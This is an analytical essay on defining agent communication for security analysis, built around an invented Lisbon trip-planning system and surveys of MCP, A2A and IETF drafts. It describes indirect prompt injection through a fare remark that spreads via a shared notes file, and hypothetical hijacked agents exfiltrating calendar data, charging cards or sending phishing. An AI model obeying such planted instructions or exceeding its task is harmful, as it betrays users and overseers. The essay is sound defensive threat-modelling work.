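# Defining communication between AI agents, users and their environment for security analysis

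## What agents exchange, and with whom

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, calls tools and works towards a goal over several steps. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses travel to introduce the difference between a model and an agent. The model on its own only produces text, such as a travel plan. An agent built around the same model can also check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. To do this, the agent has to exchange content with the user (the person who gave it the task), possibly with other agents, and with its environment. The environment is everything else the agent reads or acts on, including files, databases, web pages, and the external functions and services known as tools.

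Anyone who analyses the security of such a system has to decide early which of these exchanges count as communication. That decision largely determines which senders, recipients and messages the analysis covers, and which attacks by a hostile sender it considers, because exchanges outside the definition tend to be left out. Published definitions differ on which exchanges to include. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what passes between the parts, which depends mostly on how an agent runs.

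### The agent loop

Each time it runs, a language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces more tokens. It cannot open a file or connect to a network by itself. An ordinary program around the model does those things, and together they make up the agent. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical workflow as a cycle. The agent receives a task as text, generates more text to plan and set itself subtasks, acts through tools, observes the results, and repeats the cycle if necessary.

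OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is one example (InfoQ, 2026). The program puts the user's message and some other starting material into a JSON object (JSON is a plain-text format for structured data) and sends it to the model. The model returns a stream of events. Some contain reasoning, typically steps in a plan. Others indicate a tool call, and the program then runs the tool with the inputs the model specified and collects the output. The program adds the tool calls and reasoning to the end of the original prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model produces a "done" event, which includes a reply for the user.

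A tool call is therefore text in an agreed format. Sander and colleagues note that it is typically a JSON snippet with the required parameters, and that a developer can often add a new tool by putting its description in the prompt. The model in an AI travel agent might write a sentence of reasoning and then a snippet that names a flight-search function, a city and a date. The program detects the snippet and runs the search. The results, three flights with their prices, appear as text in the model's next input, and the model continues from there.

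Everything the model takes into account at a given step has to fit in its context window, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines as the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can use for one inference call (one run of the model). An agent might use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so it has to manage the window as it works. According to an engineering post by Anthropic, the window has to hold system instructions (the developer's standing orders), tools, external data, the message history and more. When the material outgrows the window, the program has to shorten it, drop some of it or move it elsewhere, such as to a file that the agent can reopen later.

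The most important consequence for security is that a user's order, a web page and another agent's reply all reach the model as tokens in one sequence. This is true even if the order came through a chat window, the page through a web request and the reply over an authenticated connection between two companies.

Chat formats mark who supplied each stretch of text, and model makers train their models to give the user's words more weight than words in a tool's result. But the markers are tokens like the rest of the text, and the training makes the right behaviour likely without guaranteeing it. A typical language model takes instructions and data through the same input. A well-built database application passes the query and the customer's name through separate inputs, so nothing a customer types in the name field can run as a command.

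In indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page, a file or a tool's result. The attack succeeds if the model follows those instructions as though they came from someone entitled to give them. The attacker only needs to be able to write somewhere the agent reads, and doesn't need an account on the system or a connection to the agent. This is a reason to be careful about dismissing an exchange because it doesn't look like a conversation.

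### MCP and A2A

Two open protocols come up often in this literature. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data. Its *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application in which the agent runs. It creates a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. Servers offer tools to run, resources to read and prompts, which are reusable templates. Clients and servers exchange requests, such as a call to a search tool with the search terms, and responses. The full conversation stays with the host, and each server should receive only the context it needs.

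A2A connects one agent to another. The client agent, acting for a user, first reads the remote agent's Agent Card, a JSON file that lists the agent's skills, its address and how to authenticate. It then sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The remote agent either replies with a message or opens a task, which has its own identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". It returns the task's results as artifacts. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide to the version that the project froze in March 2026, reduces the protocol to the card, message, task and artifact. The client does not see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

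In MCP, agents call tools, and a tool can also request input from the user through the agent. Under the July 2026 specification, a server that needs a confirmation or a missing detail in the middle of a call returns a result marked "input required", and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The same release removed sessions, so each request now stands alone. If a server has to keep track of something between calls, the maintainers recommend that it issue an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument. Information that developers used to keep in the connection is now in the context window, where the model can see it.

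According to the A2A project's guide to key concepts, every message has a role, which is "user" if the client sent it and "agent" if the server did. When one agent delegates work to another, its request is therefore labelled "user", even if no person wrote any of it. The guide predates version 1.0, but Ghumare's sample client for 1.0 still sets the role to "user".

The usual distinction between the protocols is that MCP is for tools and A2A is for agents. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, illustrate this with a restaurant. The manager's agent reads the restaurant's inventory system over MCP and asks suppliers' agents for ingredients over A2A. A supplier's agent can take several turns over the order and may suggest a substitute if something is out of stock. But Jones and Blount add that the boundary depends on the interaction, not on the code behind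 the endpoint, and that one system may expose both interfaces.

In *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination in LLM-Based Systems*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested the overlap by building the same group of agents twice, once over each protocol. The group turned a plain-language description into a formal model of a subject area. One agent coordinated, one produced the model, one checked its syntax and one checked it against the description. If a check failed, the group tried again. MCP could support all of this with the lighter implementation, but the developers had to handle conversation state and the life cycle of tasks in their own code. A2A provided both but was considerably more complex. The study covered a single, narrow pattern of cooperation, and Predoaia and colleagues offer their results only as design observations. Still, because agents could coordinate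 over MCP in this case, the name of the protocol is not enough to determine whether an agent is communicating with a tool or another agent.

### An example with 13 links

The following system is invented for illustration and small enough to count by hand. It involves a trip because trips are a common example in this field. Kong and colleagues, for instance, describe a user's agent that deals with the agents of hotel and train companies.

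A user, U, asks a lead agent, A0, to arrange a few days in Lisbon. U reaches A0 through a standard front-end protocol such as AG-UI, which connects an agent to the application on the user's screen. A0 delegates to three specialist agents over A2A: A1 looks for flights, A2 for hotels and A3 for things to do. Each of the four agents has one tool, which it reaches over MCP. A0's tool, T0, is the user's calendar. T1 searches for flights, T2 searches for rooms and T3 fetches web pages. All four agents also read and write a shared notes file, S, by ordinary file access. T1 gets its fares by calling an outside fare service, X.

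| Kind of link | Which links | Number | How the content travels | What might pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent | U–A0 | 1 | Front-end protocol | The request; the finished plan |
| Agent-agent | A0–A1, A0–A2, A0–A3 | 3 | A2A | "Find a flight on Friday"; a list of flights |
| Agent-tool | A0–T0, A1–T1, A2–T2, A3–T3 | 4 | MCP | A search with its parameters; the results |
| Agent-file | A0–S, A1–S, A2–S, A3–S | 4 | Ordinary file access | Dates, budget, arrival time |
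| Tool-service | T1–X | 1 | X's own interface | A fare query; fares and remarks |
| **All** | | **13** | | |

A link in this count is a direct path between two of the named parts, regardless of which way content flows. Traffic inside one part does not count, such as exchanges between A0's model and the program around it, or the step from an MCP host to its own client.

In one possible run, A0 checks the calendar through T0, writes the dates and the budget into S, and sends each specialist its share of the work. A1 calls T1, which queries X and returns the fares to A1. A1 picks a flight that lands at eleven at night and notes the time in S. A2 reads the note and looks for a hotel with a late check-in. The specialists return their results to A0, and A0 shows U a plan. The system has no A1–A2 link, so A1 never sends A2 anything directly, but A2 still chooses its hotel based on what A1 wrote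 in S.

Suppose one of the fares from X comes with a free-text remark that contains an instruction. T1 passes the remark to A1 with the price, and it enters A1's context window. If A1 copies the remark into S, it will also enter the other three agents' context windows when they next read the file. The remark will then have reached all four agents through a tool-service link, an agent-tool link and several agent-file links, without any A2A messages.

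The protocols cover this route only in part. In the architecture that Model Context Protocol describes, a server may connect to external APIs, but the client connects only to the server, so A1 has no MCP connection to X. As Ghumare points out, A2A does not describe what a remote agent calls inside its own process, so A0 would not learn of X through A2A either. The designers could have put S behind an MCP server for files, which the same architecture includes. The four file links would then have looked exactly like tool links, with the same notes passing over them.

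A0's model does much the same thing whether A0 is communicating with T0, A1 or S. It writes a call, which A0's program turns into an MCP request, an A2A message or a file operation. The result is added to the model's context window as text.

Almost everyone would call the three A2A links communication, but the other ten of the 13 links are less clear. U gives A0 an order, which one could call input rather than communication. T0 answers every request but contains no language model. S has no addressee. The link between T1 and X doesn't involve an agent, although a sentence from X can reach all four agents.

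## Choosing a starting definition

An analyst who needs to classify those ten links can start with an existing definition. The main candidate comes from the survey by Kong and colleagues, posted in June 2025 and revised that November. The wording, conditions, classes and table of earlier surveys discussed below come from the July 2025 text. The November revision added a further division into layers.

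### The wording and the two conditions

The July text defines agent communication to include all the "communication behaviors" that take place as an agent completes a task. In this process, the agent exchanges information with tools, users, other agents and so on, and coordinates its behaviour with theirs as it goes. The information can include images and sound as well as text. All of this happens "through standardized protocol frameworks", and at the end the agent "finally returns the results to the user".

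This would be circular as a definition of communication. It works better as a rule for deciding which communication is *agent* communication, for a reader who can already recognise communication. For instance, it leaves open whether a changed line in the shared notes file S is a message at all.

Kong and colleagues draw two conditions from the wording. The first, which could be called the task condition, is that an exchange must result from a task that a user assigned. Orders from one agent to another meet this condition because an analyst can trace them back to a user's original instruction. The second, the agent condition, is that at least one party must be an agent. Meeting both is enough, since the July text adds that behaviours which satisfy these conditions "can be regarded as agent communication".

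The text also gives examples of what the conditions rule out:

- a database that updates itself, or several databases that synchronise their copies, when no user has set a task;
- a user who queries a database directly to refine an instruction before giving it to an agent;
- a tool that calls another tool, such as a computation tool that calls a software library.

In the Lisbon system, the definition excludes the tool-service link between T1 and X for the same reason it excludes the link between the computation tool and its library. It also excludes any fare search that U makes alone before writing to A0.

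Kong and colleagues illustrate the task condition with two databases that synchronise with each other. This is a slightly odd choice because the databases also fail the agent condition, so the example doesn't show what the task condition does by itself. A better test would be an agent that exchanges something while it has no task, such as one that registers with a directory so that other agents can find it later. That case passes the agent condition but fails the task condition.

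Content can also travel towards an agent through all of the excluded cases. Suppose an attacker alters a hotel's description in one copy of a database, and overnight synchronisation carries the change to the copy that T2 searches. When A2 next asks T2 for rooms, it receives the altered text. Only the exchange between A2 and T2 counts as agent communication. Or suppose U copies a paragraph from a database into the request to A0. U's database query falls outside the definition, but A0 receives the paragraph with the authority of U's own words.

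But text can't influence an agent until it reaches that agent over a link that satisfies the agent condition. An analyst who examines all such links will therefore find every point of entry, including the result that T2 returns and the request that U sends. The analyst won't necessarily find out who could have written the text, or whether it would be easier to control it at the source than to filter it on arrival. That seems tolerable if the analyst records where the content on each link came from.

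Outgoing content is a little harder. A hijacked agent might use a booking tool that then charges a card through a payment service. The definition excludes the link between the tool and the payment service, but it includes the agent's order to the tool, so the charge could be stopped there.

### Three classes and nine cells

Kong and colleagues sort agent communication into three classes, according to whether the agent is communicating with a user, another agent or its environment. In their example, a user asks an agent to plan a trip to Beijing. The agent looks up the weather online, then splits up the job and finds other agents for sightseeing, tickets and hotels. Those agents do their parts, sometimes by searching a database or travel blogs, and send their results to the original agent, which reports to the user.

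The opening request and the final report are user-agent communication. The task assignments and returned results are agent-agent communication, and the weather and blog searches are agent-environment communication. The July text uses the word "interaction" for the user-agent class, on the grounds that talking to an agent is much like talking to a language model. It still counts this class as agent communication, so an analyst who left out the user's link because of the name would be misreading the survey.

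Kong and colleagues sort communication by counterparty because, they argue, different counterparties bring different weaknesses. For example, a user can type anything, and nobody can control that in advance. If they are right, each class should contain similar attacks and defences, which would make it a convenient unit for security work.

The survey's handling of indirect prompt injection suggests that the classes are less tidy than this. The user-agent part of the July text lists indirect injection among the risks that malicious users pose to agents. But the same passage describes it as input from external sources rather than users, such as retrieved documents and hidden fields in web pages. Classified by counterparty, these attacks belong to the agent-environment class. The survey has a separate part for malicious environments, so the placement may just be a matter of presentation. The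 two classes are easy to confuse because a user's prompt and a web page both end up in the same context window. A team that divided its work by class could confuse them too, and leave no one responsible for web pages.

The November revision added three layers, which describe the same exchange at different levels. Kong and colleagues' project page calls them data transmission, interaction protocols and semantic interpretation. Combining the layers with the three classes gives nine cells, each with its own list of risks and defences.

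The fare remark with the hidden instruction, from the Lisbon example, shows why the layers help. Data transmission works correctly, because the bytes arrive complete and unaltered. The interaction protocol also works, since T1 answers a valid request with a valid result. The fault is in the semantic interpretation, because A1 treats a remark about a fare as an instruction. An analysis that covered only encryption and message formats would classify this exchange as safe. If someone had changed the price in transit instead, the fault would have been in data transmission and would have required a different defence.

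The layers don't add any new exchanges. Each of the nine cells belongs to one of the three classes, so the matrix still excludes the link between T1 and X, as the July definition did. The revision adds detail about the links that definition already covered.

### What the table of 22 surveys can support

The project page describes the result as the "first precise and unified definition of agent communication" and as a way to consolidate fragmented views in the literature. The evidence for this is a table in the July text that compares 22 earlier surveys, four from 2024 and 18 from 2025. The table marks all 22 as lacking a definition of agent communication and only Kong and colleagues' own work as having one.

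That sounds decisive, but much depends on which surveys are in the table. To qualify, a survey had to be about agents driven by language models, and also had to deal with either communication or security. Kong and colleagues label the main theme of each one:

| Theme in the table | Surveys |
|---|---|
| Agent security | 10 |
| Agent communication | 7 |
| Agents in general | 2 |
| Personal agents | 1 |
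| Networks of agents ("Internet of Agents") | 1 |
| MCP security | 1 |
| **All** | **22** |

Of the 22 crosses, 15 went to surveys whose main theme isn't agent communication. It isn't surprising that a survey of agent security in general doesn't define agent communication. Of the seven surveys on communication, Kong and colleagues describe three as concentrating on MCP and one on A2A. These four cover protocols that already have a specification, so they perhaps didn't need a general definition. That leaves three broad surveys of agent communication without a definition, which is still a gap, but a much smaller one than 22 crosses suggest.

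The column of crosses in the table supports the claim that a definition was missing, but it can't show that views are fragmented. For that, at least two surveys would have to define communication differently, and none of them defines it. Evidence of disagreement has to come from what the surveys include.

The table also has a relevance score for each survey, from 4 to 8. Kong and colleagues say they assigned these scores subjectively after reading the surveys, so the scores are not a sound basis for ranking the surveys or weighting the crosses.

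The definition by Kong and colleagues may well be the first in a survey of agents driven by language models, but it is not the first account of communication between software agents. They deliberately left out research on multi-agent systems from before large language models because they thought those agents were too different for the discussion to be of much use. Researchers in that field had long been specifying communication, however. Predoaia and colleagues point to two standard message languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, in which each message is labelled with its intent, such as asking or telling. They also describe communication as part of how agents coordinate their actions and share responsibility, not only as an exchange of messages.

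*Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of systems with several language-model agents, also sorts communication by counterparty. It lists four: the agent itself, other agents, the environment and humans. The last three match the classes of Kong and colleagues. Their scheme has no place for an agent's communication with itself, unless a note that an agent writes to a file and reads later counts as an exchange with the environment. *Beyond Self-Talk* also separates explicit content, such as natural language, code and data, from implicit content, such as behavioural feedback. Implicit content could cover cases where an agent reacts to what another agent has done without having received any text from it.

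### A strict and a loose reading

The wording of the July definition requires "standardized protocol frameworks", but the two conditions don't mention protocols. An analyst can therefore read the definition strictly, counting only exchanges that run over a standard protocol, or loosely, so that the task and an agent at one end are enough.

In the Lisbon system, A1 writes the flight's arrival time to S by ordinary file access. This counts as communication with the environment on the loose reading but probably not on the strict one, although one could argue about whether a file system's interface is a standard protocol. If the designers then put S behind an MCP server, writing the same note counts as agent communication on both readings, but the danger is the same because the other agents still read the note.

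The July text gives the strict reading a fair amount of support. Its descriptions of the agent-agent and agent-environment classes both repeat the requirement for standardised protocols, though its description of the user-agent class doesn't. Much of the survey is also about protocols, with MCP and A2A as the leading examples, and Kong and colleagues present agent communication as a remedy for closed systems that can't work with anything outside them.

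That last argument, however, also creates the worst problem for the strict reading. According to the July text, the mainstream multi-agent systems of the time were closed and relied on private interaction mechanisms. If only standardised protocols count, then the agents in most of those systems were not communicating with each other, however many messages they exchanged. This is unlikely to be the intended meaning in a survey of agent communication security.

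The survey also applies its definition loosely. The July text's list of protocols that an earlier survey missed includes function calling, the basic mechanism behind a tool call. The July text also covers PXP, a protocol in which human experts and agents take turns accepting or disputing each other's predictions, though it notes that PXP was not made for agents driven by language models. In the Beijing example, a plain online search for the weather counts as a typical case of agent-environment communication. The sentence that makes the two conditions sufficient also supports a loose reading.

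The most charitable reading is probably that the phrase about protocols describes the kind of communication Kong and colleagues hope to see, while the conditions determine what counts as agent communication. The other phrases in the wording would then be descriptive too. This reading suits security analysis better, because if "finally returns the results to the user" were a requirement, a task that crashed halfway would contain no agent communication, and neither would one in which an attacker took over the agent and no result came back. Security analysts particularly want to examine such runs.

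The strict reading is still useful because a standard protocol has a published specification, so an analyst can check how it authenticates the parties and what a valid message looks like. A weakness in a standard protocol is also likely to affect many systems at once. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) comes close to this scope. Its description of agents as "exchanging structured messages through predefined interaction protocols" suits a comparison between protocols, but it is wider than the strict reading because a company can predefine a private protocol that nobody has standardised.

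For a security analysis of a whole system, the loose reading is the better place to start. The strict reading excludes exchanges before anyone has looked at their risk, and on a basis that has little to do with risk. The loose reading does count every file an agent opens and every clock it consults as communication, so an analyst with a large system could spend weeks listing exchanges that carry no risk. The analyst can reduce this burden afterwards by setting aside links on which no outsider can place content. The analyst can also record the protocol, if there is one, for each exchange.

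*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also looks beyond protocols. It groups other agents, memory stores and external services under agent-environment communication. It counts shared memory channels as a means of communication, alongside protocols and message passing, and its examples of vulnerabilities include poisoned memory and manipulation of a shared environment. The notes file S would therefore be in scope from the start. The scheme puts tool calls in a separate layer for actions, but anyone who needs to distinguish between other agents, memory stores and external services has to add those distinctions back.

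### Exchanges without a task

The task condition is easy to apply in the travel examples, where a person asks for something and everything else follows. It is harder to apply when agents run on a schedule. Suppose U asks A0 to check fares to Lisbon every morning for a month. On the tenth morning, U is asleep and hasn't asked for anything that day. Kong and colleagues would presumably trace that morning's exchanges back to U's original instruction, just as they would trace an order from A0 to A1. That works well enough, because the original instruction still applies on the tenth morning.

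The trace is weaker if a company sets up an agent to read every email from suppliers. The sender of an email isn't the user, and nobody has assigned a task that day. The condition holds if we count the employee who configured the agent as the user and the configuration as the task. But "task" then includes anything the agent was set up to do, possibly years ago and by someone who has since left, so an analyst can no longer learn much from the condition about who wants the exchange to happen.

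Agents that go beyond their instructions raise a different difficulty. Suppose U asks only for flight options, and A1 also writes to an airline to complain about its baggage rules. Whether U's task drove that exchange depends on whether "drove" refers to cause or purpose. The task caused the exchange, because A1 would not have been running without it, but the complaint did not serve the task's purpose, because it does nothing to find a flight.

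The choice between cause and purpose matters a great deal for security. For example, the remark from X might contain an instruction to send U's calendar entries to an outside address, and A1 might obey. That exchange would serve only the attacker. If "task-driven" means that an exchange must serve the user's task, the theft doesn't count as agent communication, and the analysis leaves out the most harmful event in the system.

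The causal reading fits Kong and colleagues' survey better, although the July text doesn't discuss this choice. The text covers compromised agents at length, including agents that send phishing emails on a user's behalf or put false figures into a financial forecast. No user's task calls for these actions, so a definition based on purpose would exclude them.

If the task condition requires only that a task caused the exchange, it excludes almost nothing that the agent condition would include. The exchanges it does exclude are mostly housekeeping, such as an agent registering with a directory before anyone needs it, or fetching the descriptions of its tools when it starts up. An attacker could plant an instruction in one of those descriptions. The planted text does no harm until the model reads it during a task, and from then on the exchange is in scope. Because the fetch happened earlier,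 however, an analyst who starts the list of exchanges at the user's request will not see how the text got in.

The task condition may work better as a question to ask about every exchange than as a requirement for counting it as communication. If the analyst records which task led to each exchange, the email to the airline and the theft of the calendar both stand out, because U's request led to them but they do not serve it. Making the condition a requirement risks excluding both from the analysis.

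### Where other surveys draw the line

Other surveys of the field set their scope without a general definition of this kind. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang et al., 2025) classifies protocols as either context-oriented, connecting an agent to data and tools, or inter-agent, and as either general-purpose or domain-specific. It compares protocols on criteria such as security, scalability and latency to help readers choose one for a given situation. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham et al., 2025) identifies its subject in the subtitle as MCP, A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Network Protocol.

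Two surveys from 2026 followed the work of Kong and colleagues. The April survey by Yuan and colleagues uses three layers drawn from human communication, and its project page is titled *Human-inspired framework for agent communication*. The June survey by Sander and colleagues is a technical taxonomy that begins with agents and multi-agent systems, then covers the protocols that let them coordinate in a standard way.

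| Survey | How it marks out the subject | What it was built for |
|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, July 2025 text | By counterparty: exchanges that a user's task sets off, with an agent at one end or both | Sorting attacks and defences |
| Yang and colleagues | By type of protocol: context-oriented or inter-agent, general or domain-specific | Choosing a protocol |
| Ehtesham and colleagues | By name: four protocols | Comparing routes to interoperability |
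| Yuan and colleagues | By level: exchange of signals, shared structure, shared meaning | Showing that protocols give too little support to meaning |
| Sander and colleagues | By protocol, within systems of language-model agents | Classifying protocols by their technical features |

Everyone in the table except Kong and colleagues begins with protocols, which helps explain the crosses in the table of 22 surveys. Someone comparing a chosen set of protocols doesn't need a definition of communication, because the choice of protocols fixes the scope. This method works well for helping a developer decide between MCP and A2A, but for a security analysis it has the same drawback as the strict reading. A note in S that travels by ordinary file access belongs to no protocol on the list, and it has no obvious place in any of these surveys.

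The differences are also evidence of disagreement, unlike the column of crosses. Even documents written for internet engineers differ on whether to include users. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025) starts with communication between agents and users, whereas a draft on multi-agent security submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, lists links to agents, orchestrators and tools or services, but none to users. Each choice may suit its own document, but someone who combined the two without noticing the difference would end up with a threat analysis that left out some of the parties in the system it was meant to protect.

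The definition by Kong and colleagues has no obvious successor yet and, with some changes, is a reasonable starting point. The agent condition can stay, but the references to standard protocols and returned results should go, and the definition should no longer require a task. A working version might read: *agent communication is any passage of content between an agent and something outside it, by whatever path, whether or not a user's task called for it.* For each exchange, the analyst records the counterparty, any protocol used, any task that led to it, and where the content came from before that exchange.

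This version includes A1's note in S and the email to the airline. It still excludes the link between T1 and X, but the record lists X as the source of what T1 returns to A1. The main drawback is a longer initial list, including many exchanges that will turn out not to matter. This version also requires saying where an agent ends and what is "outside it", which is not always easy when a tool can contain its own language model.

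## Deciding who the parties are

The working definition counts any passage of content between an agent and something outside it as communication, so the analyst has to decide where each agent ends and what sort of party is on the other side. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026), written to guide the IETF's work on protocols for agents, provides a set of terms for this. It is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress that a new version can replace at any time and that lapses within six months. The August 2026 version lapses in February 2027.

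### The draft's terms and exclusions

| Term | Meaning in the August 2026 draft | In the Lisbon system |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Autonomous software that perceives its environment, keeps internal state and acts to reach set goals | A0, A1, A2, A3 |
| User | A human who submits a request or task to an agent | U |
| Tool | An external service that an agent invokes to get data or perform an operation | T0, T1, T2, T3 |
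| Mediator | A go-between for tools, databases and other resources that agents need but cannot reach directly | T1, arguably |
| Agent-to-agent communication | Direct or brokered communication between agents, where the broker is another agent or a coordination service | The three A2A links |

T1 appears twice because A1 can reach the fare service X only through T1. Reddy and colleagues note that MCP servers follow the mediator pattern. The terms therefore work better as names for roles than for kinds of software, and one program can have several roles.

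The shared notes file S has no obvious place in the table. The draft mentions an agent's environment without defining it, and a file doesn't fit well under "service". Sander and colleagues avoid this gap by sorting counterparties into agents and "context", which covers everything that isn't an agent. The drawback is that this puts U's calendar, the notes file and a stranger's web service in the same group.

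In the draft, a user is always a human, so a scheduled program that submits a task is not a user. A0 is not a user either when it delegates to A1, although an analyst who identified the parties from the role field in an A2A log would list it as one.

The definition of a tool adds that it "is not necessarily an agent and may not participate in agent-to-agent communication". "May not" could mean that a tool might not take part, or that it must not. The words "not necessarily" suggest the first meaning. An analyst who takes it to mean "must not" could wrongly conclude that nothing registered as a tool ever exchanges content with other agents.

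Reddy and colleagues cover the interface between a client application and an agent, but not the link between the user and that application. They also exclude an agent's internal processing, including its planning and the calls to its model, because none of this is visible on the protocol interface. They added the sentence on internal processing after their May version.

Both exclusions make sense in a document about protocols, but a security analyst can't simply copy them. U presumably reaches A0 through an app. Naming the app as a part splits the U–A0 link into U–app and app–A0, raising the total from 13 links to 14. The draft covers only the app–A0 link. Internal processing can also involve another company. If A0's model runs on a provider's servers, every call sends the provider whatever is in A0's context window. The analyst may decide to trust the provider, but should list it before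 deciding.

### Reasons for setting the user's link apart

Kong and colleagues call the user's link to an agent "interaction" because it resembles ordinary language-model use. That resemblance also means that attacks on language models carry over to agents. Their survey covers jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), images with tiny changes that lead a model to follow harmful instructions, and inputs that make an agent do needless reasoning. It also covers attacks on users, in which a compromised agent builds a psychological profile of the user or tries to shape the user's opinions.

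*Agentic AI communications* (2026), an IETF blog post that its author presents as personal opinion, gives a different reason. Communication between a human and an agent is often specific to that agent, so the author sees little need to standardise it. Links between agents, or between agents and tools, often join different organisations, so they need standards.

That argument is reasonable for deciding where to spend effort on standards, but it has no bearing on risk. If anything, a link that each vendor designs in its own way deserves more of an analyst's time, because there is no shared specification to check it against. In the post's own example, an agent books a restaurant table through another company's agent, and safety also depends on the link to the user, who has to confirm any payment.

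Reddy and colleagues describe a similar step for delegated work. An agent can pause and ask the agent that delegated the task to authorise a specific action, and that agent may pass the question on to the user. The request has to describe the action and its effect, but their draft doesn't cover what the client application then shows the user. If A2 asks to book a non-refundable room for 900 euros and the app displays only "Confirm booking?", U can approve the booking without seeing the price or that it is non-refundable, even if every message between the agents is correct.

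### Two questions for each counterparty

It is more useful to distinguish the parties by asking whether each can choose what to send and whose authority its content carries.

A person can choose what to reply, and so can an agent, because a language model composes its reply. A calculator can't, because the request determines the answer. A file can't choose anything either, but whoever wrote it could, so we should ask about the writer instead. For S in the Lisbon system, that means asking about the four agents that write there.

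Remote tools are harder to classify. The program behind T1 may be as simple as a calculator, but its operator can replace it at any time. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) describes MCP tools as independently written and distributed services that may come from untrusted parties. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) adds that a successful authorisation doesn't establish that the program now handling the call is the one the client expects. Unless the analyst controls the tool or can verify what is running, it is safer to assume that the tool can choose.

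Nearly every remote service then counts as able to choose, so the question largely fails to separate agents from tools. This matters less for security than it seems, because agents and tools still differ in who can influence the choice. An ordinary tool usually misbehaves because its operator is hostile or someone has broken into it, but an agent with an honest operator and intact code can still misbehave because of a sentence on a web page. It therefore helps to record whether a counterparty's replies depend on a model that reads text from outsiders.

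"Authority" means both the right to give the receiver instructions and permission to act on someone's behalf. Both usually lead back to a person or an organisation. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) makes this point about systems in which companies share data under contract. An agent has no legal personality and isn't a party to the contract. An organisation signed it, and the process that handles the data may be three delegations away from that organisation.

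Reddy and colleagues require every agent in a chain to derive its permission to act from the agent that started the chain, not from an intermediary's own permissions. No agent may pass on more permissions than it received. If U allows A0 to look up flights but not to buy them, A1 doesn't gain the right to buy them just because its own company has an account with the airline.

Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave includes rules about who has the right to instruct them. That right depends on a party's role in the conversation, not the kind of entity it is. When an agent directs sub-agents, they should treat it as an operator (the business that deploys the model) or a user. The directing agent should treat their output as information and need not obey any instructions in it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the company's own framework for deciding which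 instructions apply, the Chain of Command. These documents describe what the laboratories intend, so an analyst still has to test whether a given model behaves that way.

Under Anthropic's rule, one link can carry authority in one direction and none in the other. The question about authority therefore needs an answer for each direction. For content that reaches A0, the answers might be:

| Source | Can it choose what to send? | Right to instruct A0 |
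|---|---|---|
| U | Yes | Yes |
| A1, in its reply | Yes, and text from X can influence it | None |
| T0, the calendar | No, if U controls the program, but people who send U invitations can | None |
| S, the notes file | No, but all four agents can | None of its own; a note may repeat U's wishes |

### Tools that contain agents, and agents offered as tools

Suppose the company behind T1 adds a language model that reads the remarks from X and picks the best fares. A1 calls T1 as before and receives a list in the same format.

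T1 could still be called a tool because nothing has changed on the link. Jones and Blount would presumably agree, since they draw the boundary by the interaction and not by the code behind the endpoint. This works well for choosing a protocol, but the code matters for security because an instruction in one of X's remarks can now influence T1 as well as A1. T1 might drop the cheapest fares without passing on any suspicious text for A1's program to detect.

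Calling T1 an agent also brings the T1–X link within the working definition, so all 13 links would then count. However, A1's designers may not know that T1 has changed. MCP's Sampling feature let a server ask the client for a model's output, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. The maintainers deprecated it in Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026), and servers should now call model providers directly. Servers never had to use Sampling, but a request showed that the server was trying to use a model. Without such requests, an analyst has to ask the tool's operator whether it uses a model, or assume that it may.

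Developers who deliberately offer an agent as a tool know what is behind the interface, but the label can still mislead others. In the MCP version of the system in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, each agent was a server with a single tool, which the researchers call "nearly equivalent to the agent". Two of the four agents used no language model. One checked syntax with an ordinary parser, and the other ran a fixed workflow. The same interface therefore covered both a language model that wrote solutions and a parser that could only accept them or list their errors.

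Conversely, *Use an Agent as a Tool (A2A)*, a tutorial for a developer framework, shows how to let one agent use another as a tool over A2A.

Keeping such an agent registered as a tool is useful because the host can apply its existing permissions, logs and input checks for tools, and the calling agent can call it as a simple function. But the registration should not decide the agent's classification. An analyst can use one column for how the host reaches a party and another for what the party is. Such an agent would be "tool" in the first column and "agent" in the second, while the parser would be "tool" in both, whatever its developers call it.

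### Sub-agents and memory

A0 might start a sub-agent to read 200 hotel reviews and return a summary. The sub-agent runs the same model on the same machine as A0 and exists only until it finishes the task.

One option is to treat the sub-agent as part of A0's internal processing. A single developer controls both agents, they need no outside protocol, and nobody else can address the sub-agent. Jones and Blount also distinguish a "local subagent" from the collaboration between independent agents that A2A is meant for. The other option is to treat the sub-agent as a party, because it has its own context window and reads text that A0 never receives. If a review contains an instruction, the sub-agent can follow it and return a distorted summary.

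The second option is better for security whenever a sub-agent reads outside content. Sharing a model is no reason for trust, because the same model can behave very differently after reading different text, and an instruction that works on one copy will probably work on another. Anthropic's rule about sub-agents' output applies even when both agents are Claude. Lee and Lee go further and treat the sub-agents' runtimes and every agent's planning model as untrusted. Listing hundreds of short-lived sub-agents separately would waste time, but one entry can cover all those that read the same kind of source with the same permissions.

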